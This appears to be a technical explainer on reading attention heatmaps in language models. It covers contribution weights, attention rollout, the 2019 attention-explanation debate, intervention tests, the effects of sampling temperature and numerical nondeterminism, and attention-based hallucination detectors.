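The contribution weights in a row add up to 1, like attention weights, but they can be negative. A token with a contribution weight of −0.2 adds a vector that has a negative component along the output's direction. Deleting one token's contribution while keeping the others the same shrinks the output's component along its original direction by exactly the fraction $c_{ij}$.

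Two tokens are enough to reverse the order:

| Token | Attention weight | *f*(*x*) | Contribution | Length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | (0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The output is (0.4, 0.8). A heatmap would show A as four times as important as B, while the contribution weights show the opposite.

When there are only two tokens, length and contribution weight always rank them in the same order. With three, the rankings can differ. They do in the earlier example with "nine", "blue" and "the", if we assume that the output matrix preserves lengths and angles. "Nine" has more attention than "the" (0.114 against 0.042) and a longer contribution (0.114 against 0.059). But the output points almost entirely in the direction of "blue", which is at a right angle to the contribution from "nine". As a result, "nine" has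 a contribution weight of 0.006, compared with 0.026 for "the".

Direction matters in real models too. In Llama 3.1 8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that attention weight alone accounted for 45% of the variance in contribution weights among tokens after the first. Attention weight multiplied by length accounted for 58%, and attention weight multiplied by the cosine accounted for 83%. With the first token included, attention weight alone accounted for under 6%, which is expected if that token often serves as a no-op sink.

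Contribution weights are hard to read when contributions nearly cancel and leave a small output. If two contributions are (1, 0) and (−0.9, 0), the output is (0.1, 0) and the contribution weights are 10 and −9. These weights are correct, but a colour scale from 0 to 1 would misrepresent them. The weights also depend on which output is used. Cunningham and Muça Cirone define one version relative to the head's own output and another relative to the sum over all heads in the layer. A token can reinforce its own head's output and still have a negative contribution weight in the layer, because the other heads' outputs point the other way.

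Either measure can support the head-output reading, provided the caption states which one it is. Neither says what later layers did with the output.

### Positions and tokens

A position's contribution is computed from its vector, which by the middle layers holds information from many other tokens. In the Zambia text described earlier, the weight from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 when the country was changed to Zambia. Luger and colleagues also tried Lusaka, Zambia's capital, which gave 0.10, and the other 51 African countries, which gave a median of 0.27. The head therefore distinguished places that belonged in the text from places that didn't, although the word "a" has nothing to do with either.

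They found the reason with query-key attribution, a method that breaks an attention score into parts. It starts from features, which are directions in the model's vectors that a separately trained dictionary associates with recognisable properties, such as "Zambia". If feature *f* has strength $a_f$ at the query position and feature *g* has strength $b_g$ at the key position, the score is approximately

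$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_f \sum_g a_f\, b_g\, \frac{(d_f W_Q) \cdot (d_g W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_f$ and $d_g$ are the features' directions. Each term is one pair's share of the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Ivory" has an Ivory Coast feature of strength 2, that "a" has a Zambia feature of strength 3, and that the fraction for this pair is 0.8. The pair then adds 4.8 points to the score. In the real example, the largest term did pair an Ivory Coast feature at the query with a Zambia feature at the key. An earlier head had written that Zambia feature there after attending to the nonprofit's name.

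Output attribution does the same for what the head writes, pairing features at the attended position with features in the output. In a poem, one head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query-key attribution paired the two words' similar vowel sounds, while the output attribution showed the head copying the line break.

Neither kind of attribution establishes a general rule. For example, one head links the two halves of a year. The tokenizer splits all years from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and both the attention patterns and the attributions suggested that the head handled all of them. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Looking at more examples of a single year, such as 1776, would not have revealed this limit.

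*LLMs Explain't* makes the stronger claim that deeper vectors no longer correspond to tokens. By the middle layers, a position's vector was much less similar to its original token vector. That alone doesn't show that the model has lost the token, because a later layer may store the same information in another direction. More worrying for people who read heatmaps, the plots still looked linguistically structured after the researchers shuffled the token vectors, swapped positions or added noise to the attention scores. A plausible pattern is therefore weak evidence that the head has found a relation between words.

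Even when a position still represents its word, the relevant word on the query side may change with depth. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues show that early layers attend from "a" to the German "ein", while later layers attend from the same position to "Schüler" as they predict the next word, "student".

### Attention rollout

If information reaches a position in several steps, one can try to trace it by combining the attention patterns of all layers. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes two methods. Attention rollout multiplies the patterns of successive layers. Attention flow treats the layers as a network of pipes, with attention weights as capacities, and calculates the largest possible flow between two points. The paper reports that both methods correlate better with model predictions than raw attention does, and that rollout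 generally gives sharper maps.

This example, again with invented weights, follows the route from the nonprofit's name through "a" to "Ivory". In the earlier layer, "a" attends to the name with weight 0.8 and to itself with weight 0.2, while "Ivory" attends only to itself. In the later layer, "Ivory" attends to "a" with weight 0.9 and to itself with weight 0.1. Multiplying the weights along the route gives the name a share of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in the result.

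This calculation leaves out the residual connection, which carries each position's old vector forward. To account for it, a common version of rollout averages each attention pattern with one in which every token attends only to itself. "Ivory" then attends to "a" with weight 0.45, "a" attends to the name with weight 0.40, and the name's share falls to 0.18. The equal weighting is an assumption, because the true proportion depends on the lengths and directions of the vectors and differs between layers.

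Rollout also assumes that attention weights are proportions of information, which the two-token example contradicts, and that the multi-layer perceptrons between attention layers don't change what each position represents. It usually averages the heads first, so if only one of 32 heads attends from "Ivory" to "a", its weight of 0.9 adds less than 0.03 to the average.

In models with a causal mask, rollout is also biased toward the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so any share the backward trace assigns to it stays there. Suppose every later token gives the first token a fifth of its attention in each of 32 layers, and the residual connection counts for half. The other tokens together then keep only $0.9^{32}$, or about 3%, and the first token gets the remaining 97%. If the first token is a no-op sink, rollout assigns almost all of the weight to a token that contributed very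 little, so it is best used to suggest routes worth testing.

### The dispute of 2019

The best-known debate over whether attention explains a model's output predates today's language models. It concerned small text classifiers, in which a network, typically recurrent, encoded the text as vectors, one attention layer combined them, and a final layer predicted a label. The numerical results don't carry over to models with thousands of attention heads, but the arguments still apply.

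Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explained predictions, they should rank words similarly to other measures of importance. They compared the weights with the gradient, which estimates how much the prediction would respond to a small change in a word, and with the change in the prediction when they removed the word. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement with gradients was about 0.37 for film reviews and around 0.1 for newsgroup posts. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the agreement rose to about 0.65 on both.

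They then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the trained classifier fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". Randomly reassigning the weights to other words changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. An optimisation procedure also found weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction of 0.01. For many texts in every dataset, very different weights gave nearly the same prediction. Exceptions included hospital records that indicated diabetes, where a few words carried most of the evidence and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

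In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors that go into the attention layer by their effect on the output. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and compared the effect with that of removing a random weight instead. Removing the largest weight usually had the larger effect. On one dataset, 8.7% of texts changed label only when the largest weight was removed, and 1.3% only when the random one was. But in 84 to 90% of texts across four datasets, neither removal changed the label.

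They then removed vectors in order of attention until the label changed, and repeated the test in order of gradient. For every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without that mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Both papers found that attention is a better guide to which words matter when each vector still represents its own word. Mixing may also explain why changing the weights often had so little effect. If every vector already contains much of the same evidence, selecting different ones changes the output very little.

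Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other importance measures but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text without showing that any model would produce them. A second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

In one of several tests of their own, they trained classifiers with uniform attention to see whether attention was needed. In another, they trained complete alternative models to give the same predictions as the original with different attention. They then used the attention weights from the original and alternative models to guide a simpler classifier that saw each word without its context. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

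| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Simple classifier, original weights | Simple classifier, alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On two news tasks, uniform attention lowered the score by less than one point. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these tasks because a model that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. On three of the remaining four tasks, the original weights helped a second classifier much more than the alternatives did. This is good evidence that training had put attention on informative words, but weaker evidence about why the original model made its predictions. A weight can mark a word that is useful to the second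 classifier without having caused the original model's prediction.

The alternative models also partly confirmed the original criticism, because on all four tasks some of them matched the original model's accuracy with clearly different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can still provide a plausible explanation, meaning one that makes sense to people, but that researchers should hesitate to treat it as the one faithful account of how the model reached its answer. A plausible explanation is not enough to support the answer reading, which requires a faithful one.

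*Order in the Court* (2021) lists proposals for making attention more faithful and notes that Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone should rely on attention when other importance measures exist. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses attention to explain a legal classifier, but checks how predictions change without the most-attended sentences.

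### Evidence from language models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone extended the comparison to four current language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each head, they scored every token by its average importance to all later positions. They then set the highest-scoring tokens' value vectors to zero throughout the model and measured how much worse it predicted text. They also removed the lowest-scoring tokens, which should do little damage if the scores are right. Contribution weights gave the best results at every removal rate and raw attention weights gave the worst, with length-based measures in between.

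The test slightly favours contribution weights, because they are calculated from the same vectors it removes. The main results leave out sink tokens, whose removal would have distorted the comparison. Still, for ordinary tokens, raw attention was the worst of the four guides in all four models. This result is based on averages over many rows, so it can't confirm or refute the reading of a particular cell.

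A separate experiment supports a more cautious view of no-op sinks. Gradually shrinking the first token's value vectors to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B made predictions steadily worse. These vectors are short, but they point slightly away from those of the other tokens and so partly cancel them. Many contributions that each look negligible in their own head can matter together.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* recounts that Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 attention heads one at a time in 2019 and found that most contributed little to performance. The heads with the highest average attention weights weren't necessarily the most important. The review treats visualisation as a source of hypotheses and intervention as the way to test them, which is reasonable, although interventions can also mislead.

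### Comparing interventions

Four interventions are common, and they change different amounts of the computation.

| Test | What changes | What a clear effect shows | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a position | The prompt, and so every head | The model's answer depends on that part of the prompt | The shorter prompt may call for a different answer |
| Block one attention edge | One cell in one head | The answer depends on that head reading that position | The freed weight goes to other tokens |
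| Patch a head's output | One vector, copied from another run | The head carries information that can change the answer | The combined state may never occur naturally |
| Ablate a head | The head's whole output | The answer depends on that head | Other heads may hide the effect, or the replacement may cause damage |

**Deleting a position** is the least specific test. Deleting "blue" from the key prompt leaves "The spare key is in the drawer", so "drawer" becomes a good continuation. The probability of "blue" would fall even if the head in the heatmap did nothing. Deletion also lowers the position of every later token by one. The earlier swap of "blue" for "green" avoids both problems.

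**Blocking an edge** comes closest to testing a dark cell's effect on the output. As in the earlier removal of "blue", the software can hide the token before the softmax or delete only its contribution. Serrano and Smith's rescaling is equivalent to hiding, and they chose it to avoid shrinking the output in a way that never occurred in training. Cunningham and Muça Cirone delete contributions. Hiding a token gives the other tokens more weight, which may itself cause an effect, especially if the hidden token is a sink.

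If blocking the edge has no effect, information about "blue" may have reached the answer another way. The next token, "drawer", can attend to "blue" in an early layer, and the final "the" can then get the colour by attending to "drawer". Blocking the direct edge in every head would leave that route open. Researchers sometimes block attention to a whole sentence in a model's written reasoning, which closes more routes but gives less information about any one head.

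**Patching** copies part of one run into another. One could run the prompt with "green drawer", save the head's output at the final "the", and insert it at the same place in the run with "blue drawer". If the probability of "green" rises sharply, the head's output carries information about the colour that later layers can use.

Patching only the attention pattern is a different test. The head may well attend to token 13 with the same weight in both runs, because its role is to find the word after an earlier "the", whatever colour that word names. Copying the pattern would then change nothing, even if the head supplied the answer. Patching can only detect the effect of something that differs between the two runs, so testing the pattern requires a pair of prompts that make the head attend to different positions.

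**Ablating a head** replaces its output with something uninformative, usually zero or the head's average output over many texts. Suppose the head's output is (0.156, 1.730), as in the three-token example, and its average is (0.5, 1.5). Replacing the output with zero changes it by a vector of length 1.74, but using the average changes it by only 0.41. Later layers may depend on the constant part of the output regardless of the text, so zero ablation can make a head look important for "blue" when it mainly supplies a constant.

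### Redundancy and compensation

Ablation can also make an important head look unimportant. Suppose "top" is the only likely alternative to "blue", and two heads each add 3 points to the lead of "blue" in the next-token scores. With both heads, the lead is 6 and the probability of "blue" is 0.998. Without one of them, the lead is 3 and the probability is still 0.953. Without both, the probability is 0.5. Someone who ablated the heads one at a time and looked only at the chosen word would conclude that neither mattered. The score difference is more informative because it falls by 3 points each time.

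Compensation is harder to detect. When the first head is ablated, a later head may add 2.5 points that it didn't add in the original run, so the lead falls only from 6 to 5.5. To exclude this compensation, one can ablate the first head while holding all later heads at their original outputs. The lead then falls to 3. The first result shows that the model can do almost as well without the head, and the second shows that the head supplied 3 of the 6 points in the run that produced the text.

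*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that redundancy and compensation undermine a common definition of importance, which assumes that removing one component has the same effect whatever the others are doing. If two heads back each other up, importance is a property of the pair. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, and testing them all takes a lot of compute, so in practice researchers have to choose candidates. Similar attention patterns are one reasonable basis for the choice.

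These tests also need a control, because an intervention may change the answer simply by disturbing the model. A useful control applies the same change to another edge with a similar weight, or to another head in the same layer. If blocking the edge to "blue" lowers the score of "blue" by 2 points and blocking comparable edges lowers it by 0.1, general disturbance is unlikely to explain the difference. The test should also confirm that the intervention had its intended effect inside the head, as the experiment that raised attention to function words did.

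Disagreement between the tests can show where to look next. If patching in the "green" output changes the answer but ablating the head doesn't, the head can supply the colour, though other heads probably can too. If ablation lowers the score of "blue" but blocking the edge to "blue" doesn't, the head may be reading the colour from "drawer" or contributing something unrelated to the colour. Blocking the edges to both words would distinguish between these explanations.

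## How sampling temperature and top-k sampling change the pattern

Suppose a model completes the key prompt once at T = 0.2 and once at T = 1.5, and writes "blue drawer" both times. The two heatmaps are identical apart from rounding. If the second run writes "top drawer" instead, the heatmaps differ only from row 32 onwards.

### Why the rows stay the same

Let $x_{1:i}$ be the first *i* tokens and θ the model's parameters. The claim is that row *i* of every head depends on nothing else:

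$$A_i^{(\text{layer},\,\text{head})} = F^{(\text{layer},\,\text{head})}(x_{1:i};\, \theta)$$

The proof is by induction on the layers. Each vector entering the first layer depends only on its token, its position and θ. Suppose the vectors entering some layer at positions 1 to *i* depend only on $x_{1:i}$ and θ. The queries, keys and values at those positions then depend only on $x_{1:i}$ and θ too. The causal mask limits row *i* to those positions, so the same is true of its attention weights. The layer computes its output at position *i* from these weights and vectors, so the vectors entering the next layer also have this property.

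The temperature T divides the next-token scores *z* only after all this. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) accordingly writes the temperature outside the transformer function. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes decoding methods in general as ways of producing text from the next-token distribution at each step.

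Top-k and top-p sampling also act on that distribution. Top-k sampling keeps the set *V* of the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Both then rescale what is left:

$$p'(w) = \frac{p(w)}{\sum_{u \in V} p(u)} \quad \text{for } w \in V, \qquad p'(w) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

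The sampling settings *k*, *p* and T can affect attention only through the token the program draws. This assumes that the software handles the cache the same way in both runs. A replay therefore needs the saved tokens but not the sampling settings. If two heatmaps of the same tokens differ visibly, the sampling temperature isn't the reason.

### One step with three branches

Suppose the next-token scores are 2, 1 and 0 for tokens A, B and C. If the program draws A, a certain head at the next step gives a source sentence a total weight of 0.60. After B the weight is 0.20, and after C it is 0.05. The expected attention to the source is the average over the three branches:

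$$\bar a = \sum_w p(w)\, a(w)$$

| Setting | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Expected attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Top-2, T = 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

The weights within each branch are the same in every row of the table, and no branch has a weight of 0.45. Temperature changes only the mix of branches, so the last column doesn't show that a lower temperature makes the head attend more to the source.

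The direction of the change also depends on the example. The derivative of $\bar a$ with respect to 1/T is the covariance, over the possible next tokens, between a token's score and the attention that follows it. Here the covariance is positive because the most probable token leads to the most attention. If the three weights were 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60 instead, the expected attention would fall from 0.14 at T = 1 to 0.05 under greedy decoding.

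Logged probabilities can differ from the ones used for sampling. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), inference software such as vLLM typically reports log-probabilities from the raw scores, as if T were 1. At T = 0.5, A's logged probability would be 0.67, although the program draws it 87% of the time.

### What each setting hides

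Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it shows only one branch. In the example that branch has a probability of 0.67, but if 20 successive steps had the same scores, only about 3 in 10,000 rollouts at T = 1 would match the greedy text. *Blink of an eye* (2025) studies critical windows, the short stretches of generation that determine which kind of outcome a text reaches. It notes that such windows can't exist at T = 0, where the model has only one mode of behaviour.

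Greedy decoding can leave out the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. The Aithos Foundation reports that between T = 0 and T = 0.5, the rate of safety violations rose from about 3% to about 50% for DeepSeek models and 25% for Qwen models, while Mistral's rate fell as the temperature rose. If these figures hold up, a researcher looking for the attention heads behind such violations would find few examples in greedy output from DeepSeek and Qwen.

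Greedy decoding can also produce unusually repetitive text. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large assigns a phrase a higher probability each time it repeats, so maximising probability can trap the model in a loop. Shi and colleagues still saw considerable repetition from greedy decoding in Llama-2-7B, but much less in its chat version. In a loop, every word has many earlier copies, so an induction head has many places to attend. A heatmap of that text is correct, but it is a poor basis for claims about how the head behaves in ordinary prose.

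Top-k sampling removes rare branches entirely. With top-2 sampling, C never appears in any number of rollouts, and nothing in the sample shows that it is missing. The loss adds up over a text. If truncation removes 2% of the probability at each step, 87% of 100-token rollouts sampled without truncation contain at least one token that the truncated sampler could not have drawn.

A fixed *k* also removes very different amounts of probability at different steps. Holtzman and colleagues show that the distribution is sometimes flat over hundreds of reasonable words and sometimes concentrated on a few. Top-p sampling adapts to this, but still removes the tail. They removed it because tens of thousands of improbable tokens together receive too much probability, and sampling from all of them made GPT-2 Large incoherent. Truncation is therefore sensible for writing a story, but it removes many of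 the mistakes that a researcher would need in order to study how attention behaves after one.

A high temperature has the opposite effect, because it adds prefixes that the model seldom produces in use. Going from T = 1 to T = 2 doubles the probability of C. If ten successive steps had these scores, drawing the third choice at every step would become about 1,400 times as likely, though still very rare. *Blink of an eye* gives default temperatures of 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.7 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.0 for a Phi-3 model. A model normally run at 0.6 would draw C three times as often even at T = 1.

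Temperatures at either extreme also move the text away from human writing. *SOL* (2026) measured the distance between GPT-2 Large's output and human web text at five temperatures from 0.7 to 1.3. The distance was smallest at 0.9 or 1.0, depending on the model that represented the texts, and clearly larger at 0.7 and 1.3. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of GPT-2 and Pythia, in which the text changed from repetitive at low temperatures to incoherent at high ones.

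The effect of the sampling settings depends on the model. Shi and colleagues measured the average entropy of the next-token distribution as two models wrote news text, and found 2.37 for Llama-2-7B and 0.52 for its chat version. When nearly all the probability is on one token, moderate changes in *T*, *k* or *p* rarely change which token is drawn, so the later rows of the attention pattern rarely change either.

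### Order of operations, penalties and beams

Temperature scaling and top-k sampling give the same distribution in either order. Dividing the scores $z$ by the temperature $T$ doesn't change their ranking, so top-k keeps the same *k* tokens, and the ratio of the probabilities of any two kept tokens $i$ and $j$ is $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$ in both cases.

With top-p sampling the order does matter, because the cutoff depends on the probabilities. If the software applies the temperature first, with p = 0.9 and T = 2, A and B have a combined probability of only 0.81, so C survives and the expected attention is 0.37. If it truncates first, A and B have a combined probability of 0.91, so C drops out. The temperature then splits the probability 0.62 to 0.38 between A and B, and the expected attention is 0.45. A methods section that reports only "T = 2, p = 0.9" doesn't specify which order was used.

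Repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, so unlike temperature, they can change which token scores highest. In the key prompt, "blue" had a score of 3, "top" had 1 and "red" had 0. "Blue" already occurs in the prompt, so a penalty that counts prompt tokens and subtracts 2.5 lowers its score to 0.5, and greedy decoding picks "top". Row 31 of the heatmap doesn't change, and its dark cell is still under "blue". Someone who saw only the heatmap and the answer might conclude that the model hadn't used the token it attended to, when the penalty had lowered that token's score.

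Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts at once and returns one at the end. Each candidate's attention rows are correct for its own prefix. But a tool that records attention during generation also records rows for candidates the search later discards, so it has to track which rows belong to the final text.

### Why T = 0 need not reproduce a run

Greedy decoding, which is what T = 0 means in practice, removes the random draw, but two runs can still compute slightly different scores.

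Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the order of summation in fast GPU software depends on the shape of the computation, which varies with how many requests the server processes together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the computation can be repeatable for a given batch, but that users cannot control which batch a request joins.

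Greedy decoding magnifies such differences when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose one token's logit is 0.01 higher than the other's, and rounding makes it 0.01 lower. If these are the only candidates, that token's probability falls from 50.25% to 49.75% at T = 1, but from 100% to 0% under greedy decoding. From that token on, the runs with and without the rounding error have different prefixes, and their attention patterns can differ as much as those of any two texts.

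*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding in five batch settings. When the prompt ran in a batch of eight identical copies, the output differed from token 58 onwards from the output when it ran alone. The outputs from the other three batches, of 32 and 128 requests, matched the output when it ran alone. One prompt is too few to estimate how often such differences occur.

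Number formats have a larger effect. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, on the same hardware. The two formats gave different outputs for between 49% and 100% of prompts across six models and three benchmarks. Recomputing the final scores in 32 bits when the top two were close raised exact agreement by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU, but the benefit disappeared in batches of eight or more. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that switching the hardware or batch configuration changed the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on over 90% of mathematics problems in BF16 and on 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic.

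Sending requests one at a time doesn't eliminate all rounding differences. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent them this way and examined how reusing cached keys and values changes the output. Reuse changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass, which changes the rounding. A plotting tool has a similar effect when it takes text that the model wrote token by token and processes it in one pass. The invariance result holds only up to this numerical noise, which is usually invisible in a heatmap except in layers with top-k attention.

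Rerunning a prompt at T = 0 to get its heatmaps is therefore risky. A fixed random seed doesn't help, because it controls only the random draws, not the scores. Feeding the saved tokens back into the model avoids the problem. If two greedy runs have diverged, comparing them row by row makes sense only for the tokens before the first one that differs.

### Detecting hallucinations from attention

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict the invariance result. Its detector, LapEigvals, was trained to recognise wrong answers from attention patterns alone, and it worked better on answers sampled at higher temperatures.

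LapEigvals computes one number for each token *i* in each head, the average attention that the token receives from itself and all later tokens, minus the attention it gives itself:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{n - i + 1} \sum_{u \ge i} A_{ui} - A_{ii}$$

These numbers are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. In the three-token example, the row for "the" is 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042. If the row for "blue" is 0.6 and 0.4, the value for "nine" is (1 + 0.6 + 0.114)/3 − 1 = −0.43, the value for "blue" is (0.4 + 0.844)/2 − 0.4 = 0.22, and the value for "the" is 0. The detector takes up to 100 of the largest values from each head, compresses them, and passes them to a logistic regression. It doesn't use their positions.

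Binkowski and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5 on six question-answering datasets and used GPT-4o-mini to judge which answers were wrong. They report AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

To study temperature, they used Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Higher temperatures usually produce more wrong answers, so for each temperature they drew 1,000 wrong and 1,000 correct answers, trained the detectors on them, and repeated this ten times. AUROC rose with temperature for LapEigvals and for the other attention-based detectors they compared. The full datasets, without this balancing, give a less uniform result for LapEigvals:

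| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, T = 0.1 | T = 1 | Llama-3.2-3B, T = 0.1 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.836 | 0.830 | 0.801 | 0.812 |
| HaluEval | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.857 | 0.828 |
| NQOpen | 0.793 | 0.827 | 0.779 | 0.693 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.757 |
| TriviaQA | 0.872 | 0.889 | 0.826 | 0.832 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.743 | 0.787 |

AUROC rises in nine of the twelve comparisons, mostly by less than 0.02, and the largest change is a fall of 0.086. Binkowski and colleagues write that detectors trained at T = 1 consistently do better, but that claim is too strong for these results, each of which comes from a single training run.

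### Can the softmax explain it?

Binkowski and colleagues suggest that properties of the softmax may make detection easier at higher temperatures, citing Veličković and colleagues' work on how attention spreads out over more tokens, but they leave the question to future research. The invariance result already rules out a direct effect. T changes the softmax over the vocabulary, not the one in attention, so recomputing attention at T = 0.1 for answers sampled at T = 1 leaves every feature and the AUROC unchanged.

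The improvement must therefore come from which answers are in the sample. In their setup, the tokens before the answer are a fixed set of examples and the question, so the attention rows for those tokens are identical at both temperatures. For any one question, only the answer's tokens can change the features.

This could happen in several ways. At a low temperature, a wrong answer usually consists of the model's most probable tokens, so the model may process it much like a correct one. At T = 1, some wrong answers start with an improbable token, and the attention rows after it may look different. Binkowski and colleagues also mention that hallucinations may be of different kinds at different temperatures. If errors at T = 1 are more obvious, GPT-4o-mini may label them more accurately, which would raise the measured AUROC without any change in attention.

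Answer length is another possible explanation, and the only one that would involve the attention softmax. If answers at T = 1 are longer, their attention rows contain more tokens, and dilution can change the weights. Balancing the number of correct and wrong answers doesn't balance their lengths or ensure that both groups contain the same questions.

Temperature seems to have little general effect on detectors that don't use attention. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) found an AUROC between 66 and 68% at every temperature from 0.2 to 1. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) found only marginal changes, including occasional slight gains. The detectors in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) did not improve consistently either. These studies use different models and questions, so they can't rule out an effect specific to attention, but they are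 evidence against the idea that hallucinations are simply easier to detect at higher temperatures.

*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) leaves single-answer detectors out of its temperature test because they are deterministic and so unaffected by temperature. This is true for a given answer, but sampling the answers at different temperatures gives the detector different texts to judge, which can change its accuracy.

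*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) comes closest to a second test. Its detector uses a measure of how concentrated each head's attention rows are. This measure equals $1 - 1/E_2$, where $E_2$ is the effective number of attended tokens. The researchers trained the detector on nearly greedy answers and tested it on answers sampled at T = 1.

| Model and dataset | AUROC, near-greedy | AUROC, T = 1 | Model's accuracy, near-greedy | Accuracy, T = 1 |
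|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedMCQA | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.12 |

The detector transfers well on the first two datasets. On MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, it performs much worse, and the models' accuracy falls below the 25% expected from guessing. Many of those answers may have been malformed as well as wrong, which would make them unlike the texts the detector was trained on. Such a large drop in accuracy isn't typical of multiple-choice tests. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze) found no statistically significant change in nine models' accuracy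 between T = 0 and T = 1.

Few studies both vary the decoding settings and measure attention. These two do, but they use attention to predict errors and don't report how much weight a given source receives at each temperature. There seems to be no comparable work on top-k or top-p sampling. For LapEigvals, a more informative experiment would pair a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, match them for length, and record whether the wrong one was the model's first choice. If the advantage of T = 1 disappeared among first-choice errors, the improbable tokens would be the likely explanation for that advantage.

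## How many sampled texts a claim about attention needs

One correct attention pattern is enough to show that a head put most of its weight on "blue" in a particular text, but not that it does so whenever the model answers that prompt. That broader claim covers all the texts the model might write from the prompt at stated sampling settings, and a single rollout is only one sample of them.

All rollouts of the key prompt share their first 31 rows, so a claim about those rows needs no sampling. Later rows can vary. In the earlier example with three possible next tokens, the expected attention to the source was 0.45 at T = 1, but every rollout differs from that average by at least 0.15, and ten rollouts have a 39% chance of missing the third token.

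A claim that something never happens needs the most rollouts. If a pattern appears in none of 100 rollouts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. One long rollout cannot replace several short ones, because its thousands of rows all depend on the same early tokens.

### Resampling a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a trace, before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences in a trace that most influence what follows. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a DeepSeek model with 1,920 attention heads, at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95. They chose ten math problems that the model solves 25 to 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces average 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

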